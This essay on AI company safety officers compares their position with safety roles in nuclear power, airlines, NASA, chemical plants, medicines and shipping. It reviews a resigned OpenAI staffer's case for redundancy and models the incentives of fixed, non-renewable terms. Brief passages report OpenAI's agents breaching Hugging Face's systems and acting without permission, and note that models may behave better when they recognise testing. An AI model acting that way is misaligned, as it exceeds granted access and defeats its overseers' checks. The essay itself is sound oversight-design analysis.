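Severance rules can reduce the temptation. The company could fix the amount when it appoints the officer, for example at one year's pay, and require the independent directors to approve anything above it. The amount has to be large enough that an officer with a mortgage can afford dismissal, but not so large that the officer would welcome it. No payment should depend on the officer's silence about safety.

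The company could also treat every early departure as a removal. The Indian draft has a similar rule, under which a bank would have to report a risk officer's early exit and the reasons for it, even if the officer had resigned. Before a resignation took effect at an AI company, the independent directors could interview the officer without the chief executive present and ask which decisions the officer had been about to make.

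## Safety officers in nuclear power, aviation, spaceflight and other hazardous industries

Nuclear plants, airlines, drug factories and shipping companies have employed people in jobs like a safety officer's for decades. Most of these people work for the company they check, and the company can usually replace them. Some employers need a regulator's permission before a successor can start, while others can appoint one without anyone's permission.

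### Nuclear plants and hospitals

American nuclear plants have quality assurance staff, who check that other people have done safety-related work correctly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, requires these staff to report to managers senior enough to give them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations" (Appendix B to Part 50 of its regulations, as republished on CustomsMobile). The company that runs the plant chooses the staff, can dismiss them and decides how long they serve.

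This rule is more useful than the many that call for independence without specifying from what, because it identifies cost and schedule as the pressure. An AI company could adopt nearly the same words for its safety officer, replacing cost and schedule with revenue and release dates.

The NRC also limits removal by reorganisation. Under section 50.54 of its regulations, a plant operator can reorganise its quality assurance staff without NRC approval if they keep the authority and independence that Appendix B requires. The operator needs approval before making any change that would weaken the commitments in its approved quality programme. OpenAI needed no such approval to put safety under a vice-president who was also responsible for research.

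A US hospital that treats patients with radioactive material must have a radiation safety officer. Under the federal regulations for medical licences (eCFR), the hospital's management appoints the officer, who must agree in writing to be responsible for the radiation protection programme. A good time for a candidate to ask for more staff is before signing this agreement.

Management must give the officer enough authority, time and resources to identify problems, start corrective action and "stop unsafe operations". Appendix B gives quality assurance staff at reactors very similar powers, but not the power to stop anything. A plant can add that power in its own quality programme.

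A hospital generally needs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to amend its licence before it changes its radiation safety officer, so if an officer stops a treatment, the hospital can't quickly replace them with someone more agreeable. The application has to set out the new officer's training and experience. A qualified stand-in can do the job for up to 60 days a year. The hospital must notify the NRC within 30 days when a stand-in starts or an officer leaves permanently.

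These rules do more to control who replaces a safety officer than to protect the officer from being removed. They don't require the hospital to explain why the officer left, so it could dismiss a strict officer and propose a lenient one with the right qualifications. An AI company could easily copy the limit on stand-ins, which would stop a chief executive from running the company for a year with an acting safety officer.

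A regulator can also give way to commercial pressure. In autumn 2001 the NRC wanted reactors at risk of a certain kind of cracking to shut down for inspection by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, asked for more time, and the NRC let the reactor run until mid-February. In March 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a lining less than a centimetre thick to hold back the pressurised water.

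The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the financial cost. FirstEnergy's internal review found that its quality assurance staff had failed too. Appendix B had been in force for about thirty years. The lid came close to failing even though the plant had formally independent staff and a regulator with the power to close it.

### Airlines

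The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires large American airlines to employ a full-time director of safety. The airline chooses and can dismiss the director, but must tell the FAA within 10 days of a change or a vacancy. The director has no legal power to ground an aircraft.

The law requires each airline to have an accountable executive, who is senior to the director and has ultimate responsibility for safety. This executive controls the airline's money and staff and has final authority over its operations. The director advises and monitors. This division is sensible because the executive, who can overrule the director's advice, can't later deny responsibility for safety.

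Lower-ranking airline staff can stop a flight. Before a scheduled flight leaves, the captain and a dispatcher on the ground must both sign a release, and they may do so only if both believe the flight can be made safely. Either can keep the aircraft on the ground by refusing, and both hold personal FAA licences that they could lose. Anthropic's policy also has a joint decision, between the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, but it has no equally plain rule for what happens if one of them refuses. Adding one sentence to the policy could adopt the airline rule and let either of them withhold approval.

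### Boeing's unit members

Some Boeing employees resemble an AI company's safety officer more closely because they have sign-off authority over their own employer's products. The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check every part of every new aircraft, so it authorises Boeing to approve designs and issue certificates on its behalf. The employees who do this work, called unit members, represent the FAA, but Boeing pays them.

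Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Congressional investigators later published the results of a survey Boeing had done in 2016, while it was getting the aircraft certified. Of the respondents who did certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, 39% had felt undue pressure, and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it.

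Under a law Congress passed in December 2020, the FAA must now approve each new unit member at a company like Boeing, and a supervisor who harasses or threatens one to influence a decision can be fined. The law also counts it as interference to give unit members other duties that conflict with their work for the FAA.

The same law set up a panel of outside experts, which reviewed Boeing's documents, interviewed more than 250 people and reported in February 2024. It found that Boeing had reorganised the management of its unit members, which reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that some remained, particularly in decisions about salary and whom to lay off first. The panel also found that senior managers and other employees described the company's safety culture differently.

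A supervisor who can't legally threaten a unit member may still influence their pay rise, and the unit member will probably never be able to prove why it was small. This is easier to fix for a single safety officer, whose pay the independent directors can set, than for a large group of specialists whose pay has to fit the rest of the company's.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for hundreds of violations between September 2023 and February 2024. According to the FAA, a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed a unit member to sign off on a 737 MAX to meet the company's delivery schedule, although the member had determined that the aircraft did not comply with the standards. So the pressure had continued under the new law. The FAA did find out about it, which an outside body might never do at an AI company. Still, the proposed fine was small for Boeing, especially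 for so many violations.

The FAA has also sanctioned Boeing by restricting its authorisation. It stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. FAA inspectors issued them instead. In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's overall authorisation for three years, and that September it let the company issue some of these certificates again, in alternate weeks. Such a restriction threatens Boeing more than a fine does, because Boeing can't deliver an aircraft without a certificate.

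### NASA after Columbia

NASA regulates the safety of its own crewed spacecraft. On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam about the size of a suitcase struck the space shuttle Columbia's left wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers didn't obtain them. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

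In August 2003 the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for their resources and couldn't do detailed analyses of their own, so cost and schedule could influence their judgement without anyone intending it. They could approve the programme's analysis, or argue against it in a meeting where the other side nearly always had more information.

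At NASA, safety staff's lack of resources to support their objections was a bigger problem than managers punishing them for objecting. An AI company's safety officer who lost their analysts would be in much the same position.

The board recommended that NASA create an independent engineering authority to control technical requirements and any exceptions to them. Headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The board also recommended giving the safety office at headquarters its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

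NASA set up the engineering authority in 2005 under its chief engineer. The following year a new administrator, Michael Griffin, replaced it with separate authorities for engineering, safety and health, working largely through NASA's field centres. This was less centralised than the board had wanted, but programmes still don't pay for the posts. When a programme manager and one of the authorities disagree, either can take the dispute up their own chain of command, as far as the administrator.

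The arrangement had an early test in June 2006. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, advised against launching the shuttle Discovery because more foam might break off. Griffin overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely.

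The safe landing is weak evidence of who was right, since a flight with even a 5% chance of disaster would usually land safely. But in 2003 the engineers' worries never properly reached NASA's leaders, whereas in 2006 two senior officials put their objections on record, and the administrator had to overrule them openly and explain why. This is much like letting independent directors overrule a safety officer in writing, except that the administrator was also responsible for getting the shuttle to fly.

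### Chemical plants and medicines

Germany's emissions control law requires operators of the most hazardous chemical plants to appoint a major-accident officer. The officer advises the operator, monitors the plant's safety, reports faults that could cause an accident and writes an annual report. Before making an investment decision that could affect safety, the operator must ask for the officer's opinion early enough for it to influence the decision.

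If the officer and the plant manager can't agree, the officer may take a proposal to top management, which must give reasons if it rejects the proposal. The law doesn't give the officer a general power to stop production, but the operator may delegate to the officer the power to make decisions when something has gone wrong at the plant.

The officer has much stronger job protection than most people in similar posts. The operator can dismiss an officer on its staff only for a reason serious enough to justify dismissal without notice, and this protection lasts for a year after the officer leaves the post. The extra year prevents an operator from removing an officer from the post and then immediately dismissing them for a lesser reason.

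The operator can still take away the post. It may not penalise the officer for doing the work, but it can appoint somebody else without just cause, which it would need to replace a data protection officer. An operator annoyed by its major-accident officer might therefore move the officer to another department on the same salary. Keeping the salary protects the officer's family from hardship and probably makes the officer more willing to speak up, but it protects the plant's neighbours less well. An AI company would have to protect the post as well as the salary of a safety officer with sign-off authority.

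The local authority gets notice of the appointment and of any change. It can demand a different officer if the current one lacks the necessary expertise or reliability, so an operator that appoints someone unqualified because they won't cause trouble risks having to replace them.

In the European Union, no drug manufacturer may release a batch of medicine until a "qualified person" has certified it. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, this person must ensure that each batch complies with the law and with the medicine's marketing authorisation, the official approval that describes what the medicine contains and how to make it. The manufacturer appoints and pays the qualified person, who generally needs a relevant university degree and at least two years' practical experience.

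The qualified person has the strongest sign-off authority in any of these industries. They don't have to persuade anyone to hold back a batch, because it can't leave the warehouse until they certify it. But the directive gives them no special protection against dismissal. The manufacturer must inform the regulator immediately if it replaces the qualified person unexpectedly. It must also always have at least one, so dismissing its only qualified person would stop its sales.

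A manufacturer with several qualified people could ask a second one to certify a batch that the first had refused. The second would then be answerable for it, and would want to know why the first had refused. An AI company with more than one safety officer could adopt a rule that once one officer has refused to approve a model, nobody else may approve it without first telling the directors about the refusal.

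National authorities can suspend a qualified person who neglects the job, and some countries can prosecute. Refusing a good batch costs the employer money but breaks no law, so a qualified person in doubt has a personal reason to refuse. A safety officer at an AI company usually has the opposite incentive, because an officer who refuses to approve a model can lose money or the job, while one who approves a model that later causes harm may face no legal consequences.

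Making AI safety officers personally liable would correct this imbalance, but perhaps too much. A qualified person can check a batch against a written specification and prove afterwards that they did, whereas a safety officer would be legally responsible for a judgement about something nobody fully understands. Many good candidates would decline the job, and those who accepted might refuse to approve anything. It seems fairer to hold officers liable for hiding evidence, or for signing without reading it, than for an honest mistake.

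### Ships and oil rigs

The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in March 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. International rules that came into force in 1998 require shipping companies to name a designated person ashore, who has direct access to the highest level of management. This person monitors safety on each ship and makes sure the ship gets enough resources and support. The rules leave the power to stop with the ship's captain, who has overriding authority on safety.

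American offshore oil rules go further. Since 2013, they have required operators to give everyone on board stop-work authority, which lets them halt any task that poses an imminent danger without fear of reprisal. One person on each installation has ultimate work authority and decides when work can resume.

Giving everyone the power to stop work helps only if somebody recognises the danger. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig already had this power under company policy when the rig exploded in April 2010, killing eleven of them. Nobody used it in time, apparently because the people in charge had misread a pressure test and thought the well was safe.

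### How rare fixed terms are

The table sets out the legal position for each role.

| Role | Who appoints | Who can remove | Term | What they can stop | Outside force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor quality assurance staff, US | The plant's operator | The operator | None | Nothing under Appendix B itself | NRC licence and inspectors |
| Radiation safety officer in medicine, US | Hospital management | Management, but a successor needs a licence amendment | None; stand-ins limited to 60 days a year | Unsafe operations | NRC licence |
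| Airline director of safety, US | The airline | The airline, which must tell the FAA | None | Nothing by law | FAA certificate |
| Boeing unit member | Boeing, with FAA approval | Boeing or the FAA | None | Approval of a design or aircraft | FAA control of Boeing's authorisation |
| NASA head of safety | NASA's administrator | The administrator | None | Nothing the administrator can't overrule | Congress and accident boards |
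| Major-accident officer, Germany | The plant's operator | The operator, but dismissal from employment needs just cause | None | Only what the operator delegates | Local authority, which can demand a replacement |
| Qualified person, EU | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | None | Any batch of medicine | Medicines regulator and personal liability |
| Designated person ashore | The shipping company | The company | None | Nothing by rule | Certificates from the ship's flag state |
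| Offshore worker, US | Nobody; every worker has the authority | Nobody, while they work there | None | Work that poses imminent danger | Offshore safety regulator |

None of the nine has a fixed term. The clearest case of one elsewhere is in the US Navy, whose nuclear reactor programme the Columbia board held up to NASA as an example of good safety management. The admiral who directs the programme serves for eight years, much longer than most admirals stay in one job, though the Navy and the Department of Energy can shorten or extend the term. The admiral is responsible for building and running the reactors as well as for their safety, so the job differs from that of a safety officer who checks other people's work.

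Time limits apply more often to companies and government inspectors than to safety officers. Boeing must renew its authorisation, hospitals their licences and shipping companies their safety certificates. The NRC moves its resident inspectors at nuclear plants to a different site after some years.

A hazardous industry can operate for decades without fixed terms for its safety officers, which puts some burden of proof on anyone who wants them for AI companies. This doesn't show that fixed terms would fail, because legislators may never have considered them for these posts, and expertise in one plant or process takes a long time to build up.

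Licences seem to provide part of the protection instead. They best protect the qualified person and the radiation safety officer, because the employer can't legally carry on as normal without a suitable person in the post. The airline's director of safety and the designated person ashore are protected less directly. A regulator might object if one of them left after a quarrel, but the company could keep operating in the meantime.

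Davis-Besse and Boeing are evidence that this outside support can fail. In each case, the regulator had ample power but was for a time too accommodating or too reliant on the company. People study these cases because something went wrong, so the cases don't show how often a licence quietly stopped a manager from overruling a safety officer. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a future AI regulator would make internal protections unnecessary.

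### David Robinson's argument for redundancy

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years at the company and published an essay in *The Atlantic*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) gives long extracts from the essay, which TechCrunch had quoted.

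Robinson's main criticism is that OpenAI works by trial and error. It releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. He thinks this guarantees occasional failures, which get bigger as the systems become more capable. In his main example, OpenAI's own agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A safety staffer who quit OpenAI wants the leading AI companies to run themselves like nuclear plants or busy airports, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", so that one person's mistake would not be enough to cause a disaster. He wrote that he had never met a colleague there with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he added (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

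Redundancy in this sense means having several safeguards, any one of which could prevent the accident. It works well only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose three people review a model separately, and each would miss a certain danger 10% of the time. All three would miss it once in a thousand times. But if they all rely on the same evaluation, and that evaluation fails to detect the danger 5% of the time, the danger gets past all three about 5% of the time, or some fifty times as often.

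Robinson's argument is therefore a reason not to rely too heavily on a safety officer. Even an officer with perfect job security can be tired or wrong about a model. If the officer, the directors and the outside reviewers all read the same summary from the research department, their three checks may amount to only one, because an error in the summary could mislead them all. NASA had this problem before the Columbia accident, when its safety staff depended on the shuttle programme's analysis. A company could reduce the problem by giving the officer enough money to commission a few evaluations from people who haven't seen the researchers' results.

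Robinson also thought that rules and new laws were not enough without a change of culture. He thought about staying to fight for that change, but wrote that he and his colleagues were too busy "sprinting" to consider it properly. He concluded that stronger incentives from outside the company were much of the answer. That fits the older industries, where people inside a company have usually had somebody outside it to back them up.

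OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was tightening the security of its testing and improving the monitoring of its models. Constantin reports that OpenAI shelved the launch of a new model the same week because the model had failed the company's own safety tests, which gives some support to the first claim. A company that learns only by releasing models and waiting for trouble would not have done that. But one shelved launch doesn't answer the complaints about missing expertise and staff having no time to plan.

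Robinson is also only one witness from one company, and he left unhappy and hired a public relations firm, as he acknowledged. His account of what he saw deserves more weight than his claim that nuclear methods would work, because he said nobody he worked with had any experience of them.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Safety officers in older industries rely on standards set by someone other than their employer. An American radiation worker may normally receive at most 50 millisieverts a year, measured by a badge. If a hospital worker's badge shows 60 for the year, the radiation safety officer and the head of the hospital may disagree about the cause, but they are unlikely to dispute that there is a problem.

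AI companies mostly write their own thresholds, many of which depend on judgement. Whether a model is found to give a chemistry student "substantial" help towards making a weapon depends on which questions the testers ask and how hard they try to get past the filters. Robinson calls the industry's measures of how well AI systems match human values "coarse". A safety officer who refuses approval on such evidence is easier to argue with, and so easier to accuse of poor judgement, than a qualified person who refuses it because of a failed laboratory test.

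The contrast is smaller for some of the other posts. Quality assurance staff at a nuclear plant usually check whether people followed procedures, kept records and corrected faults, rather than measuring the danger directly. An AI safety officer could do the same now, by checking that the company ran every planned evaluation on the final version of the model and that nobody left out an awkward result. These checks can't show that a model is safe, but they give the officer firm grounds for refusing to sign until the company has finished the evaluations and reported all the results.

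More importantly, nobody in the United States needs a licence to train or release a powerful model, so a company that replaces its safety officer faces no risk comparable to an airline's fleet being grounded or a drug maker being unable to sell its medicine. The European Union can fine developers and order them to restrict or withdraw a model, but it doesn't approve models or safety officers in advance.

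Aviation investigators have decades of published reports on which kinds of failure kill people. AI companies have a much shorter and patchier record of accidents, and they often discover incidents late. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day in the autumn of 2026 to search 50 petabytes of records for things its agents might have done without permission.

AI companies could improve the record without waiting for a law. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system for the FAA to which pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes and near misses. They have less to fear from reporting to NASA because it doesn't regulate airlines. AI companies could fund a similar neutral body, and their safety officers would then learn from incidents at other companies as well as their own.

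Trial and error suits hazards whose first failure is small. Aviation became safe largely this way, as investigators found out why aircraft crashed and manufacturers changed the designs. A common objection to the comparison is therefore that OpenAI is doing what aviation did, only faster. The objection has some force against Robinson, who contrasts trial and error with the methods of industries that relied on it heavily. But an early aeroplane could kill only the people on it and a few on the ground, while the worst accidents that AI companies themselves worry about could kill very many people at once.

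Unlike reactors, some AI models can recognise when they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would otherwise. Experience in the nuclear industry is of limited help with this problem, so a safety officer recruited from a nuclear power station would need colleagues who understand models. Few AI researchers, however, know how to run a shift log, investigate a near miss or write a shutdown procedure that people will follow during a night shift.

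Competition is the strongest reason for AI companies to resist nuclear-style caution. An operator that shuts a nuclear power station for a month loses money, but it doesn't let a more reckless operator decide the future of the industry. Anthropic made roughly this argument about rivals when it weakened its commitment to pause. Airlines also compete fiercely, but they can work under strict limits because the FAA's rules bind all of them. The objection therefore applies mainly to one company accepting strict limits alone, and is much weaker against a rule that covers every company.

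Some people think nuclear regulation is a bad model because it has been too strict. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a complete revision of the NRC's regulations, with final rules due within 18 months, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. One proposal combines 17 changes, including some to quality assurance, according to Power Magazine. It would let plants choose a new quality standard that is closer to international practice, the NRC says. Robinson was asking AI companies to imitate the nuclear industry while the American government was trying to make that industry move faster.

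It costs a company very little to ensure that the person who checks the work doesn't answer to the person who is behind schedule. Critics of the old nuclear rules argue that they made reactors so slow and expensive to build that countries burned more coal instead, which also kills people. Delaying a useful AI model can do harm too, for instance by slowing medical research. But the critics' complaint is mostly about the cost of licensing and building reactors, and it has little bearing on who the safety checker should report to.

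## The argument for a fixed term that cannot be renewed

A company could appoint its safety officer for a set number of years, say five, and bar itself from ever reappointing that person. The officer would then have one less reason to please the chief executive, because there would be no second term to seek. None of the comparable posts in nuclear power, aviation or medicines has such a term, so the case for it has to rest on reasoning about incentives and on examples from other institutions, such as central banks and courts.

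A fixed term only sets the latest date on which the officer leaves. Unless another rule prevents it, the company can still dismiss the officer next week. Renewal and removal are therefore separate questions, and four combinations are worth comparing:

- **Open-ended post, removal at will.** The officer serves until somebody decides otherwise. This is probably the position at Anthropic.
- **Renewable term, removal at will.** The officer serves for five years and may get five more.
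- **Non-renewable term, removal at will.** The officer leaves after five years at the latest, and possibly much sooner.
- **Non-renewable term, removal for cause.** The officer serves the full five years unless the company can prove misconduct, incapacity or something similar.

Throughout, suppose that the chief executive decides on renewal and dismissal wherever the rules allow it.

### Whether anyone has proposed it

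As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a proposal to give an AI company's safety officer a fixed term that cannot be renewed, and no company is known to have tried it. The idea has no well-known advocate, though it is simple enough that somebody may have suggested it in a less prominent place.

The closest proposal is in *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), which recommends that each leading AI company have a supervisory team on its premises, with an employee's access and money from a fund that all the companies pay into. One person could stop training runs above a certain size, releases of models above a certain capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. That person would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them. This supervisor is protected because the company is not their employer.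 A safety officer on the company's own staff can't have quite the same protection, which is one reason to consider a fixed term.

The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026), a proposed ballot measure, would create a seven-member state commission to oversee the largest AI companies. Its members would serve staggered six-year terms, could be reappointed once and could be removed only for cause. For five years after leaving, they could not work for the companies they had overseen. This is close to the non-renewable model, but the possibility of reappointment gives every first-term commissioner a reason to please whoever appoints them.

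Other proposals concern the powers or existence of such posts. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues for a formal power to halt the use of AI research when there is a credible risk that somebody will turn it into a weapon. Anthropic has suggested that the law should require AI companies to name the corporate officer mainly responsible for carrying out their safety framework. Naming an officer is a necessary step towards protecting one, but it does not provide a secure term.

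### The premises

The argument depends on four claims:

1. Some safety officers soften their decisions because they want to keep the post.
2. A bar on renewal removes that motive.
3. No other source of pressure takes its place.
4. The extra independence is worth more than the experience and accountability that the company gives up.

An officer can soften a decision without approving a model they believe is dangerous. They can call a risk moderate when they would otherwise have called it serious, or accept a promise to finish an evaluation after the launch. Nobody could prove that the officer did this to keep the job, and the officer might not realise it. Anthropic has acknowledged a similar bias in the company itself. Williams and Freund explain that it rewrote its policy in February 2026 partly because the old thresholds triggered such costly precautions that the company had an incentive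 not to declare that it had reached them. An officer who wants another term has a similar incentive to understate risks.

There are also reasons to doubt the claim. Some officers don't much want to stay, and Hanretty and Koop found little sign of subservience among the longest-serving European regulators. People whose jobs are safe from the companies they oversee can also hesitate to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator. It had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Credit Suisse had no vote on whether FINMA's staff kept their jobs, so the hesitation must have had some other cause.

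The argument for a non-renewable term is most convincing where the chief executive controls reappointment. If independent directors who care about safety make the decision instead, an officer who wants a second term has a reason to be thorough. A company could therefore deal with much of the problem by moving the decision to those directors.

The bar on renewal removes the officer's motive to please the company in the hope of another term, provided that everybody believes the bar will hold. A company could get around a loosely written bar by extending the term in an emergency, or by renaming the post and appointing the same person to it. Under Delaware law, an officer serves until a successor takes over, so if the company never names one, the officer stays on from month to month. That is worse than an ordinary renewable term, because the officer could lose the post at any moment. The bar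 would have to cover extensions, acting appointments and any new post with much the same duties, and a deputy would have to take over automatically on the last day of the term.

The company must also be unable to drop the bar on renewal whenever it likes. If Anthropic put the bar in its charter, the board and the shareholders would normally both have to vote to remove it. The founders control the shareholder vote but not the board, so they would probably need support from at least some of the directors the Trust elects.

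The claim that no other pressure takes the place of renewal is the weakest of the four. A good test of a supervisor's independence, from Rosenbacke and colleagues, is to ask who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension. A bar on renewal changes neither. A chief executive who can't offer a second term can still threaten dismissal or offer a bonus or a better job. A bonus that managers set each year is in effect a small annual renewal decision.

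A better job after the term is a real possibility. In 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left Anthropic's Trust to become the company's chief global affairs officer, The Information reported. His move shows that a person can go from overseeing an AI company to a senior position inside it, and a safety officer near the end of a term would know that. It does not show that the prospect of a job influenced anything Cuéllar did as a trustee.

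Supporters of a fixed term can reply that the company can control these other pressures with separate rules. A bar on renewal also forces a chief executive to act more openly. A chief executive can let an officer worry about renewal without announcing anything, but directors and colleagues will notice a dismissal. The claim is therefore reasonable for a bar on renewal combined with those separate rules, but weak for the bar alone.

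Finally, a non-renewable term forces a company to let even a very good officer go, and few people have the skill to do the job. Suppose a cautious officer would object to eight of ten dangerous releases but drops half of those objections under pressure, and so stops four. Suppose also that with a non-renewable term officers would keep three-quarters of their objections, but the company would have to replace this officer with an average one who would object to only five. The replacement would stop 3.75, slightly fewer. The rule helps only if successors are close enough in ability to the people they replace.

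The loss of accountability may be smaller. Without the prospect of a second term as a reward for good work, an officer might become lazy or stubborn, but other methods can partly replace that incentive. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to record, before each important decision, who supplied the evidence, who objected and who decided. If a serious problem followed, reviewers would judge whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence available, whatever its outcome. They also note that a record makes somebody explain a decision but does not by itself lead to consequences. An officer who had already left would mainly risk damage to their reputation, which most people in such a post would probably care about.

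### What a refusal costs the officer

The cost to an officer of refusing to approve a model is the sum of three terms:

cost of refusing = (fall in the chance of renewal × value of a second term) + (rise in the chance of dismissal × value of the time left) + (fall in the chance of a good next job × value of that job)

The following numbers are invented, and the same ones apply to all four arrangements.

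- The officer is two years into a five-year term, so three years are left, and a second term would add five. In an open-ended post, the same officer hopes to stay for another eight years.
- Each year in the post is worth $1 million more to the officer than a year in an ordinary job.
- Refusing lowers the chance of a second term by 40 percentage points. This includes the cases in which the chief executive dismisses the officer first.
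- Where the chief executive can dismiss at will, refusing raises the chance of dismissal by 20 points. That is a smaller change, because dismissing somebody attracts more attention than letting a term end.
- A senior job at an AI company afterwards is worth $4 million more in total than an ordinary job, and refusing lowers the chance of getting one by 30 points.

| Arrangement | Renewal | Dismissal | Next job | Total |
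|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, at will | 0 | 20% × $8m = $1.6m | 30% × $4m = $1.2m | $2.8m |
| Renewable, at will | 40% × $5m = $2.0m | 20% × $3m = $0.6m | $1.2m | $3.8m |
| Non-renewable, at will | 0 | $0.6m | $1.2m | $1.8m |
| Non-renewable, for cause | 0 | 0 | $1.2m | $1.2m |

Barring renewal reduces the renewal cost to zero, and allowing removal only for cause does the same for the dismissal cost. None of the four arrangements changes the cost tied to the officer's next job, which is the whole cost in the last row. The zero for dismissal is a little optimistic, since a company can reorganise the post or pay the officer to leave. If refusing still raised the chance of losing the post by 5 percentage points, the cost would rise by $150,000.

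With these numbers, the renewable term is the worst of the four. Refusing costs the officer $1 million more than it would in an open-ended post with no protection, because the chief executive can easily and quietly let the appointment end. If letting a term end were no easier than dismissal, so that both chances changed by 20 points, refusing would cost the officer the same under either arrangement. A company considering a renewable term because it believes any term is better than none should reconsider.

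A fifth combination is an open-ended post with removal only for cause, which German data protection officers have. The renewal and dismissal parts of the total are both zero, so the total is $1.2 million, the same as for a non-renewable term with removal for cause. In practice it is probably lower, because an officer who can stay until retirement will think less about the next job than one who has to leave in three years. If the officer in the open-ended post cares half as much about the next job, the total falls to $600,000.

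Once the company can remove the officer only for cause, a fixed term adds nothing to the officer's independence and may reduce it. The better argument for the term is that it limits the damage from a bad appointment. Directors may reasonably refuse to give anyone an indefinite veto over the company's main product, but they might agree to a veto that lasts five years.

These sums matter mainly in doubtful cases. An officer who is certain that a model would cause a disaster will probably refuse it under any of the arrangements, even at a cost of $3.8 million. The money is more likely to influence an officer who thinks there is a small chance of serious harm and could defend either decision.

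### How long the term should be

Suppose a new officer needs nine months to learn how the company tests its models and whom to ask when a result looks wrong. Managers can also ignore an officer who is about to leave and wait for the successor. Suppose they do this only in the last three months, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and a longer wait would risk falling behind. The officer is then less effective for a year in total. That is half of a two-year term, a quarter of a four-year term and a sixth of a six-year term, so extending the term from two years to four helps more than extending it from four to six.

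Longer terms carry a greater risk that the officer's knowledge will go out of date, because the field changes so quickly. An officer who started when version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect, on 24 February 2026, would have worked under five versions by 8 July. Anthropic changed its definition of automated AI research in three of them. In November it declared that it had reached the threshold for such research, partly because it expected progress to run at twice its former rate. If that pace lasted, a five-year term would cover about ten years of progress at the old rate, and an officer chosen for knowing the models of 2026 could be badly out of date by 2031.

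However, frequent changes to the rules are also a reason to keep the same officer for longer. A company can weaken a policy in small steps that each look harmless, and somebody who remembers the original wording is more likely to object. If Anthropic had appointed an officer for five years in September 2023, when it published the first version of its policy, that officer would still have been in the post in February 2026, when the company dropped its commitment not to deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. An officer with a secure post could at least decline to propose such a change.

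A term should also be long enough to outlast the chief executive's current plans. If the officer has a year left, a chief executive might put off a disputed project until the successor arrives, but there is little point in doing so if the officer has four years left. A term can't be expected to outlast a founder, however. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that its founders will largely run the company indefinitely. With five-year terms, a founder who stays for fifteen years would see at least two officers leave and would have a chance to influence the choice of each successor. An open-ended post would fall vacant less often. This is a serious drawback of fixed terms at a company whose founders intend to stay, unless independent directors actually choose the officer.

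A term of four or five years seems about right. Oldham's six years make more sense for a commission of seven, whose other members can make up for one who has fallen behind. A company with a single officer could reduce the risk of the officer falling behind by paying for technical advisers and giving the officer time to study. The company should set the term in years rather than generations of models, because it decides when a new generation begins and could shorten the term by renaming its products.

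### Pay and share vesting

Giving a safety officer shares can undo much of what a fixed term achieves. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* proposes paying the people who judge a model's risks in cash, but companies do not seem to have adopted the idea widely. OpenAI offered a new head of safety $555,000 a year plus shares, according to The HR Digest's *The Ethics of Innovation*.

Unvested shares make the threat of dismissal worse. Suppose the officer in the example also has $8 million in unvested shares and would lose them on dismissal. If refusing raises the chance of dismissal by 20 points, the shares add $1.6 million to the expected cost of refusing under each of the three arrangements that allow removal at will. Refusing would then cost an officer on a non-renewable term at will $3.4 million, more than it would cost an officer in the open-ended post without shares. Removal for cause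 protects the shares as well as the job, so the last row would not change.

Technology companies commonly spread vesting over about four years and add new grants during that time. For an officer on a fixed term, the new grants are the bigger problem, because somebody has to decide their size each year. The directors could instead set all the officer's pay for the whole term on the first day. If they can't find a good candidate who will work for cash alone, they could grant a fixed number of shares that vest on set dates, even if the company dismisses the officer without cause. This is second best to cash, because the officer would still lose money if a refusal lowered the share price.

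### The final year and the next job

An officer on a non-renewable term has less to lose from dismissal as time passes. In the example, a 20-point rise in the chance of dismissal costs the officer $1 million with five years left and $200,000 with one year left. On a renewable term, the threat of non-renewal stays at $2 million until somebody decides whether to renew. The gap between the two threats is therefore widest in the final year, when an officer hoping for a second term has the most reason to be agreeable.

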